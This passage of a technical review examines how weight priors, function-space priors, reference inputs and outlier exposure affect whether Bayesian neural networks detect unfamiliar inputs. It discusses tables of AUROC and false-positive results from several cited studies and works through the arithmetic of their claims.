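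Li and colleagues point out that a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and that an object from another class may share those features. A better kernel on the raw pixels may not solve this problem. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance between features reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

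They also tested how much information the features of larger networks contain. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of networks trained on ImageNet, using labelled examples of familiar and foreign images, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from the familiar ones.

A BNN faces the same difficulty if its posterior samples all rely on similar features. They would then all classify a dog as a cat, so their disagreement would be low. The prior could prevent this only by giving enough probability to functions that separate cats from airplanes and trucks in different ways, some of which treat dogs differently from cats. An independent Gaussian on each weight was not designed to do this.

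## Experiments on prior choice and detection

If the prior determines where a BNN is uncertain, changing the weight prior should change how often the network mistakes unknown objects for known ones. Silvestro and Andermann (2020) tested this in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns* by training small networks with each of four priors and counting their confident mistakes on classes left out of training.

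### Four weight priors on four datasets

The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of ReLU units. Except with the wine data, each experiment was run ten times, with a new random choice of held-out classes each time.

| Dataset | Inputs | Known classes | Held-out classes | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian wines | 13 chemical measurements | 2 | 1 | 10 and 5 |
| Influenza A viruses | 128 frequencies from gene sequences | 5 | 6 | 20 and 5 |
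| Synthetic | 10 random features | 10 | 10 | 15 and 10 |
| MNIST digits | 784 pixels | 5 | 5 | 5 and 5 |

The influenza inputs record how often each of the 64 triplets of the letters A, C, G and T occurs in the genes for two surface proteins. A subtype such as H1N1 is a particular combination of these proteins, so an unknown subtype may share one with a known subtype. In the synthetic data, the features overlap so much that even the known classes are hard to tell apart. The MNIST networks learned from only 500 images.

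Every weight in a network had the same independent prior, one of these four:

- a uniform distribution between −5 and 5
- a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1
- a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, cut off at −5 and 5
- a Laplace distribution with scale 1

The uniform prior treats all values in its range alike, while the other three favour weights near zero.

Silvestro and Andermann sampled the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it according to how the change affects the posterior density. Each run took 100 million steps, and they used 5,000 of the resulting samples to make predictions. They counted a prediction as confident if its class had a posterior probability above 95%, estimated from how often the class came up across the samples. A confident false positive is an example of a held-out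 class that the network confidently assigns to a known class. The table gives the percentage of unknown examples that were confident false positives.

| Method | Wine | Influenza | Synthetic | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, uniform prior | 4.2 | 1.4 | 22.8 | 9.8 |
| BNN, normal prior | 6.3 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| BNN, truncated Cauchy prior | 8.3 | 0.2 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| BNN, Laplace prior | 4.2 | under 0.1 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
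| Dropout at test time | 31.3 | 33.2 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

No prior was best on every dataset, and the choice of prior mattered most for influenza. All four priors gave 100% accuracy on the known influenza subtypes, but the normal prior produced at least 40 times as many confident false positives as the Laplace prior. On MNIST, the normal prior did best, and the uniform prior produced twice as many confident false positives as it did. The truncated Cauchy prior did best on the synthetic data, and the uniform and Laplace priors tied for best on the wine data.

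Some of these differences rest on very few cases. The held-out class contains 48 wines, so 4.2% is two wines and 8.3% is four. The influenza test had about 6,000 unknown sequences over the ten runs, and the networks with the normal prior confidently misclassified about 240 of them. But sequences of one subtype resemble each other, so a network that mistakes one for a known subtype will probably mistake many. Errors on just two or three subtypes could account for all 240.

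The apparent clear advantage of BNNs over dropout was measured against a weak baseline. The experiment on synthetic data used a dropout rate of 1%. If dropout acts on the 25 hidden units, the full network stays intact in $0.99^{25}=78\%$ of the passes, so most passes give exactly the same prediction. This leaves little disagreement between passes to use for detection. On MNIST, dropout lowered the accuracy on known digits from 88% to 76%, probably because a network with five units per layer needs all of them.

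### Bayes factors as a detection score

Silvestro and Andermann also tried a score that compares the posterior probability of a class with its prior probability. The Bayes factor for class $k$ is the ratio of the two odds:

$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{P(k\mid\mathcal{D})}{1-P(k\mid\mathcal{D})}\Big/\frac{P(k)}{1-P(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for this input before training. It was estimated by running the sampler on the prior without the likelihood. A factor above 150 was treated as very strong support.

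Suppose a network with five classes gives one of them a posterior probability of 0.93, or odds of about 13 to 1. If the class had a prior probability of 0.20, the Bayes factor is 53, which is only moderate support. If it had a prior probability of 0.05, the Bayes factor is 252, because reaching the same posterior from a lower prior requires stronger evidence from the data.

A weight prior can favour some classes before any training because random weights produce uneven predictions across classes. Wenzel and colleagues had found this for single draws from a Gaussian prior. Silvestro and Andermann averaged over many draws and still found uneven class probabilities in the influenza networks under all four priors. They attribute the unevenness to how the features interact with the architecture and the weight prior.

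This imbalance is puzzling because the weights leading to each class's output have the same independent prior. Swapping two classes leaves the prior unchanged, so every class should have the same prior probability at every input when averaged over enough draws. One possible explanation is that the sampler, which moves in small steps, had not covered the whole prior. The Bayes factor would then partly correct for sampling error. A prior that treats the classes differently, such as one centred on weights from an earlier task, could produce a real imbalance.

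The Bayes factor lowered the rate of confident false positives on three of the four datasets, but a change of threshold could explain most of the reduction. With equal prior probabilities, a factor of 150 corresponds to a posterior probability that depends on the number of known classes. The table compares this probability with the results for the normal prior, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Known classes | Posterior probability equivalent to a factor of 150 | False positives, probability above 95% | False positives, factor above 150 |
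|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 2 | 99.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Influenza | 5 | 97.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 5 | 97.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Synthetic | 10 | 94.3 | 15.2 | 16.4 |

False positives fell where the Bayes factor is the stricter test and rose slightly where it is more lenient. Confident correct predictions changed in the same direction. With the normal prior, they fell from 95% to 79% of the known wines and from 49% to 39% of the known digits. These results give little evidence that the correction for uneven priors itself improves detection.

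### Known classes as a guide to unknown ones

A developer who has no unknown examples might choose the prior that performs best on known classes. Silvestro and Andermann measured this performance by informedness, the percentage of known examples that the network classifies confidently and correctly minus the percentage it classifies confidently but wrongly.

Informedness, calculated from the reported rates, was a poor guide to performance on unknown classes. On the influenza data, the normal prior had the highest informedness, 99.7%, but the most confident false positives on unknown subtypes. On MNIST, the uniform prior had the highest informedness and the worst rate on unknown digits, while the normal prior had the lowest informedness and the best rate. On the synthetic data, the truncated Cauchy prior ranked last on the known classes and first on the unknown ones.

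A fixed threshold could create such a reversal by itself, even if the uniform and normal priors were equally able to separate known digits from unknown ones. If a prior makes every prediction more confident, more digits of both kinds pass the threshold.

The Bayes factors allow a rough check of this on MNIST, because they apply a stricter threshold to the same networks. With the stricter threshold, the uniform prior gave confident correct predictions for 46% of the known digits and confident false positives for 6.8% of the unknown ones. The normal prior did better on both measures with the ordinary threshold, at 49% and 4.7%. The uniform prior therefore seems not only to make the networks more confident but also to separate known from unknown digits less well. An AUROC for each prior would have settled this.

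### The scale and the shape of the prior

The four priors differ in scale as well as in shape. The normal prior has a variance of 1, the Laplace prior 2, the truncated Cauchy prior about 2.6 and the uniform prior 8.3. On MNIST, the priors with the smallest and largest variances were also the two extremes in false positives, so scale alone might explain those results. The influenza results do not fit so simple a pattern, because the normal prior, with the smallest variance, had the most false positives. The experiment can't separate the effects of scale and shape because it didn't test each shape at several scales.

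The shape of the prior can also affect the sampler. Silvestro and Andermann report that cutting off the Cauchy distribution at ±5 hardly changed the accuracy but helped the sampler converge. They judged convergence by the effective sample size, which estimates how many independent draws a chain of correlated samples is equivalent to. A chain can have a large effective sample size even if it has missed part of the posterior. Some of the differences in results between priors could therefore come from how well the sampler explored each posterior.

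In a regression experiment, D'Angelo and Henning varied only the scale of the prior. They used HMC to fit networks to a function of one variable under two Gaussian priors. One gave every weight the same variance, and the other divided this variance by the width of the layer. The networks fitted the training data well under both priors, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

Without this division, the prior variance of the output grows with the number of hidden units $H$. For signals $h_j$ and output weights of variance $v$, and leaving out the bias, it is

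$$H\,v\,\mathrm{E}[h_j^2]$$

With 100 units and $\mathrm{E}[h_j^2]=0.5$, the output variance is 0.5 if $v=1/100$ and 50 if $v=1$. Before training, functions drawn from the unscaled prior therefore have ten times the standard deviation of those drawn from the scaled prior. Training makes both sets of functions fit the same labels but leaves them free away from the training data, so the difference in scale remains there.

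The sampler may have exaggerated or hidden part of this contrast. With the HMC settings that D'Angelo and Henning list for networks 100 units wide, a weight that the data do not constrain moves by about 0.005 per round. Over 5,000 rounds, these random moves add up to about 0.35, well below the unscaled prior's standard deviation of 1. At that width, the measured uncertainty would therefore depend partly on where the chains started.

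Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues concluded that the architecture has much more influence than the details of the weight prior, which seems to conflict with the previous conclusion. They tried Gaussian priors of many scales on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews. A wide range of scales gave good results, and every scale they tried beat a network trained with SGD. On the film reviews, they also tried a logistic prior with the same variance as the Gaussian but heavier tails. Accuracy was 86.9% with the logistic prior, 86.6% with the Gaussian and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians.

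However, all these measurements come from ordinary test data. D'Angelo and Henning cite the same study as a sign that many priors can predict well on familiar inputs, but argue that uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs may still vary drastically. For example, the influenza networks had perfect accuracy under every prior but very different error rates on unknown subtypes.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues explain their result by noting that, under a prior with large variance, nearly every sampled network is almost certain of its answer, but the average remains sensible because the networks disagree. Making the weights still larger can't make each network much more certain. If this is right, a detector based on class probabilities might also become insensitive to the prior's scale beyond some point. The HMC study did not test detection at different scales, so this remains a conjecture. The same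 reasoning does not apply to D'Angelo and Henning's regression, where the outputs can grow without limit.

### Detection with HMC samples

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues measured detection of unfamiliar images under one prior, using the same 720 samples of the ResNet-20 that had lost a lot of accuracy on corrupted photographs. They scored each image by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, and from SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

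They compared HMC with a deep ensemble and two specialised detectors. ODIN softens the class probabilities and slightly alters the image before computing the top probability. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes, allowing for correlations between features. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
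| HMC | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| ODIN | 85.8 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.2 | 99.1 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets and about equal to ODIN on CIFAR-100. But it was far behind both specialised detectors on the house numbers, which look least like the training images.

This is the best available measurement of how well a BNN with a standard Gaussian prior detects unfamiliar photographs when researchers sample its posterior carefully. It suggests that poor approximation of the posterior is not the main reason BNNs fall short of specialised detectors. One reason may be the score, the top class probability, which mixes ambiguity with disagreement between networks. Another may be the prior, whose variance the researchers chose for accuracy on held-out familiar images. The influenza and MNIST experiments suggest that a variance chosen this way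 does not necessarily suit detection.

### Heavier tails

Fortuin and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors in networks with 100 units per hidden layer, much larger than those of Silvestro and Andermann. They sampled the posterior with a mini-batch method and ran five chains for each setting. On ordinary test images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, the heavy-tailed priors gave lower error and better likelihood than the Gaussian in almost every case.

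The heavy-tailed priors improved accuracy on familiar images but not detection of unfamiliar ones. They detected unfamiliar images about as well as the Gaussian prior when the networks were trained on MNIST, and less well when the networks were trained on FashionMNIST. Their calibration was worse on MNIST and better on FashionMNIST. The Laplace prior's excellent result on influenza therefore doesn't extend to heavy-tailed priors in general.

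Researchers continue to propose heavy-tailed priors with reliability in mind. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) builds one in two stages. Each weight has a Gaussian prior, but its variance $v$ is itself random:

$$w\mid v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,v),\qquad v\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}(a,b)$$

Averaged over all values of $v$, the weight follows a Student-t distribution with $2a$ degrees of freedom. With $a=b=2$, this distribution has a variance of 2 and puts about 0.75% of its probability beyond ±5, compared with 0.04% for a Gaussian of the same variance.

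The paper argues that Gaussian priors leave a network vulnerable to outliers, and that the common practice of normalising inputs suppresses the outliers that signal epistemic uncertainty. Its method also represents the posterior and the output of every layer with Student-t distributions. If such a network detects unfamiliar inputs better than a standard BNN, the improvement may not be due to the prior alone, because the approximation differs too.

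### Small training sets

The prior should matter most when there are few training examples. Raina and Schmah trained convolutional BNNs on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits and tested them on clothing, letters, Japanese characters and characters from 50 alphabets. They also trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. They approximated the posterior with MFVI and drew 500 samples from it.

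Several of their scores use logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The conversion discards information. If all the logits rise by the same amount, for example, the probabilities do not change. For the Bayesian versions, Raina and Schmah averaged each image's logits over the posterior samples and then computed a score from the averages:

- The largest logit, where a low value is a sign of an unfamiliar image.
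- The nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the image's logits to those of its fifth-nearest training image (tenth-nearest for CIFAR-10).
- A class-aware distance, which also considers how the image relates to each class separately.

The class-aware score is

$$d(x)+d_{\min}(x)-\bar d_{\text{other}}(x)$$

where $d$ is the nearest-neighbour distance, $d_{\min}$ is the same distance within the closest class, and $\bar d_{\text{other}}$ is its average over the remaining classes. Suppose that a clear digit has a distance of 1 to its own class and 10 to the others. Its score is $1+1-10=-8$. A foreign image with distances of 4 and 6 gets $4+4-6=2$, so it seems less familiar both because it is far from every class and because no class stands out.

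The next table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets. Each pair of columns compares an ordinary network with a BNN.

| Score | MNIST, 500 images: ordinary | BNN | MNIST, 5,000 images: ordinary | BNN | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images: ordinary | BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 46.8 | 85.8 | 79.4 | 95.6 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Largest logit | 41.4 | 89.2 | 76.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
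| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86.0 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| Class-aware distance | 84.9 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Model disagreement | – | 86.7 | – | 95.3 | – | 68.7 |

With 500 digits, the BNN's advantage in entropy was very large, but the ordinary network was a weak baseline. Its AUROC was below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the characters from 50 alphabets, using its largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 5.6%, which means it ranked the characters as more familiar than real digits in nearly all comparisons. Reversing the sign of the score would have given 94.4%. The ordinary network was also less accurate at classifying the digits, with 84% against the BNN's 93%.

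The advantage depends heavily on the score. The nearest-neighbour distance worked well in the ordinary network even with 500 digits, and the BNN added nothing to it. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, the BNN gained less than two points on any score. Raina and Schmah did not include deep ensembles, so it is unclear whether the gains on MNIST need a posterior or whether averaging several ordinary networks would produce them too.

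All five Bayesian scores also became better at detecting unfamiliar data when the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 digits. This is surprising because a larger training set should rule out more functions and leave less disagreement among the rest. Better features for telling digits apart may have outweighed the reduced disagreement. The BNN's lead over the ordinary network shrank mainly because the ordinary network improved even more.

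Raina and Schmah draw a conclusion about priors from the last row of the table. On MNIST, model disagreement detected unfamiliar images almost as well as entropy did, but on CIFAR-10 it was more than 20 points worse. They attribute this to the prior, which on CIFAR-10 was a Gaussian centred on the ImageNet weights. On MNIST it was a mixture:

$$p(w)=0.75\,\mathcal{N}(w\mid 0,\,0.1^2)+0.25\,\mathcal{N}(w\mid 0,\,0.5^2)$$

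They suggest that flexible priors with several peaks represent epistemic uncertainty better. But both parts of their mixture prior are centred at zero, so it has a single peak with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their approximate posterior is also a single Gaussian for each weight, whatever the prior. The images, the architecture and the use of pretrained weights changed along with the prior. An approximate posterior that stays close to the ImageNet weights would produce little disagreement for that reason alone.

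In the MNIST experiments, the divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior was also multiplied by 0.1 during training. This has the same effect as counting every label ten times, so 500 digits count as 5,000 and the prior has less influence on the result. Measuring the prior's effect would require changing the prior while keeping the images, the network and this weighting fixed.

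## Setting and testing a prior for detection

An independent Gaussian prior on each weight gives a modeller little control over where the sampled functions disagree. In several methods, the modeller therefore first describes how the functions should behave, usually with a Gaussian process (GP), and then makes the network match that description. A common target is a GP with an RBF kernel, whose uncertainty returns to the prior level away from the data.

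### Fitting a weight prior to a Gaussian process

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, adjust only the numbers that define the weight prior, written together as $\psi$. In their simplest version, each layer has one variance for its weights and one for its biases. They look for a $\psi$ that makes functions drawn from the network's prior resemble functions drawn from the target GP.

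No formula gives the probability of a function under the network's prior, so the method compares samples. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one set of samples into the other. An equivalent definition is

$$W=\max_{\phi}\Big(\mathrm{E}_{\text{GP}}[\phi(\mathbf f)]-\mathrm{E}_{\text{network}}[\phi(\mathbf f)]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf f$ lists a function's values at a finite set of reference inputs. The test function $\phi$ turns this list into a single number, and its slope may not exceed 1. Tran and colleagues represent $\phi$ by a small neural network and repeat four steps:

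1. Draw a set of reference inputs.
2. Draw functions from the GP and from the network's prior, and record their values at these inputs.
3. Train $\phi$ for several steps to make its averages on the two groups of functions as different as possible. The difference estimates the distance.
4. Change $\psi$ slightly to reduce the distance.

Once the distance stops falling, they fix $\psi$ and sample the posterior with a mini-batch form of HMC. The fitting never uses the labels.

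In a one-dimensional regression with a gap in the training inputs, standard priors led to overconfident predictions in the gap, while the fitted priors kept the uncertainty there high. On CIFAR-10, fitting a Gaussian prior raised the accuracy of a 20-layer residual network from 85.3% to 86.9%. Fitting a more flexible prior, in which the variances are random, raised it from 87.3% to 88.2%, compared with 87.8% for an ensemble of five networks. The flexible prior also outperformed the ensemble at every severity of corruption.

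Tran and colleagues also report better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images, measured by the entropy of the predictions. However, when they fitted the network's prior to the GP on CIFAR-10, each step compared the two on only 32 images, all from the training set, so the fitting never compared them on unfamiliar images.

### Putting the function-space prior into the objective

Ordinary variational inference penalises the approximate posterior for moving away from the weight prior. In 2019, Sun and colleagues replaced this penalty with a divergence between distributions over functions. The method then maximises

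$$\mathrm{E}_q\big[\log p(y\mid f(X))\big]-\sup_{X'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X'))\,\|\,p(f(X'))\big)$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs, and the supremum is the largest divergence over all finite sets of inputs $X'$.

This objective is hard to compute. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, also note that it is not well defined for the GP priors that Sun and colleagues used. They avoid this by deriving both distributions over functions from the same architecture. The divergence between these distributions then cannot exceed the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights, which is finite.

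Two approximations make the computation feasible. The first treats the network as linear in its weights near their mean $m$:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;m)+J(x)(w-m)$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance $S$, the outputs at $X'$ are also Gaussian, with mean $f(X';m)$ and covariance $J(X')SJ(X')^\top$. The prior gives a second Gaussian in the same way, and the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. To avoid searching every possible set of inputs, Rudner and colleagues also draw a few sets of reference inputs at random and take the largest divergence among them. They admit that this estimate is crude.

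An example with one output at one reference input shows what the penalty does. Let the prior for the output be $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the approximate posterior $\mathcal N(\mu,s^2)$. The penalty is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{s}+\frac{s^2+\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

With $\sigma=10$, $\mu=5$ and $s=0.5$, this equals 2.62. Widening the spread $s$ to 8 reduces it to 0.17, but moving the average output $\mu$ to zero with $s$ still at 0.5 reduces it only to 2.50. A wide prior therefore mainly favours a large spread. The label limits the spread at a training input, but a reference input has no label.

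### How much the reference inputs contribute

Rudner and colleagues tested two kinds of reference images. Each single-colour image had the colour of a random pixel from the training set. Related images came from another dataset, which was Japanese characters for a network trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. NotMNIST contains images of letters.

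| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | FashionMNIST against NotMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 87.0 | 74.9 | 94.7 |
| MFVI | 93.1 | 88.9 | 92.1 |
| Function-space, single-colour images | 96.2 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Function-space, related images | 99.8 | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 89.2 | 83.2 | 98.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the function-space method with single-colour reference images was only 0.1 points better than MAP, less than the variation between runs. Using CIFAR-100 images instead added 3.3 points, so almost all of the method's advantage over MAP depended on the choice of reference images. MFVI is a closer comparison because it uses the same type of Gaussian over the weights. The function-space method beat MFVI by 2.6 points with single-colour images and by 5.9 points with CIFAR-100.

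For clothing, the single-colour images alone raised the AUROC against letters by 20 points over MAP, and adding the Japanese characters raised it by only two more.

The related images did not come from the test sets, so the learned uncertainty carried over to some other unfamiliar images. But the comparison favours the function-space method, since neither MAP nor the ensemble trained with these extra images. The ensemble still matched the function-space method on house numbers. An ordinary network trained with CIFAR-100 as outliers would have shown how much of the 3.3 points requires a distribution over the weights.

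The function-space method did less well on a medical task. The networks learned to diagnose diabetic eye disease from scans taken in the United States and were tested on scans taken in India with different equipment. The scans with the most uncertain predictions went to a doctor, and the table gives the percentage accuracy on the rest.

| Method | No referrals | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
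| MAP | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| MFVI | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Function-space | 87.6 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |

The function-space network was the most accurate when no scans were referred, but MFVI was more accurate once the uncertain scans were referred. The function-space network's uncertainty was therefore less useful than MFVI's for finding mistakes, even though the network was much better than MFVI at separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers.

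### Behaviour away from the reference inputs

D'Angelo and Henning point out that all these methods require choosing a region of inputs on which to impose the desired behaviour. Their example is the ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues, a weight prior whose functions approach those of a given GP as the approximation becomes finer, but only within the chosen region.

Even a perfect match at the reference inputs can leave the rest uncontrolled. Consider a model that can draw only straight lines, $f(x)=wx+b$, and fit its prior to a GP with an RBF kernel of length scale 1 at the reference inputs −1 and 1. The GP has variance 1 at both points and covariance $e^{-2}=0.135$ between them. The model matches it exactly if

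$$\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2=1,\qquad \sigma_b^2-\sigma_w^2=0.135$$

so $\sigma_b^2=0.568$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.432$. At an input of 10, however, the model's prior variance is $0.568+100\times0.432=43.8$, while the GP's is still 1. Now suppose that exact observations arrive at −1 and 1. They determine the line completely, so the model is certain about its output at 10. The GP remains as uncertain there as it was before.

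A neural network is much more flexible than a line, and more reference inputs would expose this mismatch. In two dimensions, one can scatter them over the whole region of interest, as Rudner and colleagues did for a small classification problem. This is impossible with images, because even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ images to cover.

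### Noisy inputs and example outliers

A modeller with no suitable second dataset can make reference inputs from the training data. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add random noise to the inputs in each training batch and give the outputs at these noisy inputs a wide prior. This trains the network to be uncertain just outside the training data. Their experiments include active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, and a large dataset of flight delays.

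For photographs, this uncertainty could make it harder to label noisy images correctly. Noise may also be a poor substitute for foreign objects, because a small random change to every pixel is very unlikely to turn an image of a digit into one of a shoe.

Outlier exposure uses real foreign images instead. It adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\Big]$$

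The second term is smallest when an outlier $x'$ gets equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. The function-space objective with related images also penalises certainty on inputs from outside the training set, but its penalty mainly requires the samples to disagree, whereas outlier exposure requires an even prediction from a single network.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as outliers. Detection improved on most unfamiliar datasets but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10% on shifted ones. These losses are consistent with those that Zhang, Feng and colleagues had measured under noise.

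Rudner and colleagues found no such loss when they used CIFAR-100 for the reference images. Accuracy on mildly corrupted photographs was 81.2%, compared with 78.9% for MAP. One possible reason is that a wide prior constrains the average output only weakly, so the predicted class can stay the same even when the samples disagree. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the outliers and the severity of the corruption differed.

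A classifier can also learn an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Choosing a prior before the outliers are known

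Tests on held-out familiar data cannot show how a prior behaves on unfamiliar data. In the straight-line example, the model and the GP make identical predictions at −1 and 1 whatever the labels are, so no test at those inputs can distinguish them. Real priors usually differ on familiar data too, but those differences may not predict how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs. In the four-prior experiment, performance on known classes was a poor predictor of errors on unknown ones.

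Rudner and colleagues chose the prior variance and the type of reference inputs by likelihood on a tenth of the training set. This is fair in that the test outliers did not influence the choice, but it does not guarantee that the chosen prior gives better detection than the rejected ones.

Tuning on outliers creates the opposite problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. A detector models the familiar inputs as a Gaussian with variance 1 and flags any input with low density under that model. Centring this Gaussian at 0 describes the familiar data correctly, but moving its centre infinitely far to the left maximises the AUROC, because the detector then ranks inputs by how far right they lie. The last column of the table adds outliers on the other side of the familiar inputs.

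| Centre of the model | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Far to the left | 92.1 | 7.9 |

Tuning gained seven points on the outliers it used and made the detector worse than useless on the others.

Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Their detector measured the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images. Restricting the distance to 32 feature directions, chosen using one outlier dataset, improved detection of that dataset but considerably worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals. A developer can reduce this risk by tuning on some kinds of outlier and testing on very different ones, but the test still covers only the kinds someone thought to include.

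### Sampling where the network is certain

D'Angelo and Henning propose a reverse test that needs no outliers: sample inputs on which the network is certain, and check whether they resemble the training data. They treat model disagreement as an energy, so that inputs with low disagreement are the most probable. They then use rejection sampling, which proposes inputs at random and keeps the probable ones more often. The resulting samples can be compared with the training data using a statistical measure of difference instead of by eye.

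This test would expose some failures of ReLU networks. A network without biases would produce nearly black images, and the infinitely wide network trained on pairs of digits could produce images that barely look like digits. D'Angelo and Henning expect BNNs in general to do badly on it.

High dimensions make the test difficult. Suppose the uncertainty $u(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the sampler draws inputs with density proportional to $\exp(-u(x)/\tau)$. With $\tau=1$, an input with $u=0$ is only 2.7 times as probable as one with $u=1$. Inputs on which the network is certain may occupy a tiny fraction of the space. For example, a region that covers half the range of each of 784 pixels fills only $10^{-236}$ of it. Almost every sample would then be an input on which the network is uncertain, even with a perfect detector. A very small $\tau$ would correct this, but random proposals would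 almost never land in the region of low uncertainty, so the sampler would have to search for it and could miss parts of it. Finding a strange image on which the network is certain is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one.

The test also favours detection over generalisation, because a network that recognises blurred dogs correctly and confidently could fail by producing them as samples.

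### Whether uncertainty answers the right question

Li and colleagues object that high uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity, and their objection applies whatever the prior. Uncertainty can be high for a familiar image that is ambiguous, and low for an unfamiliar image that shares the features of a known class.

Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label. In tests of networks trained on ImageNet, uncertainty scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks' predictions for images of striped textures were so confident that detection was close to guessing. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, a detector that used the top class probability and accepted 95% of familiar images missed 66.5% of foreign images on average.

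Larger networks with more pretraining did better but did not solve the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, whose classes do not overlap with the training classes, a ResNet-18 missed 83% of the images, and a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data missed 56%.

These results are for single networks, and model disagreement could at least help with the ambiguous photographs. But Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is also flawed, because with unlimited familiar data the posterior collapses onto one weight setting and disagreement vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained a Bayesian linear classifier on the features of a fixed ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching that of the MAP solution.

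The argument does not hold for every weight in a full BNN. A weight on a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its prior distribution however many images are added, so the posterior never collapses completely. Raina and Schmah also found that detection improved when their training set grew from 500 to 5,000 digits. But weights that the data leave undetermined help detection only in part. They make networks drawn from the posterior disagree when an image differs from the training images in directions in which those images do not vary. Random noise changes an image in this way, but a correct label for a noisy image is often more useful than a warning. A photograph of an unknown animal may differ very little in those directions, so these weights may do little to help detect it.

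Another reply is that users sometimes need to know only whether the label is in doubt. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another classed about 95% of the examples in SNLI as familiar, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, with sentences based on image captions. If the model labels these examples correctly, most users would not want a warning. Li and colleagues themselves recommend deciding in advance whether a system should generalise to a shift or detect it.

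For detection, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input $x$ is foreign. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{foreign})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

Broad pretraining can supply information about the numerator, as reference images and example outliers do. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected these images much better than other networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet.
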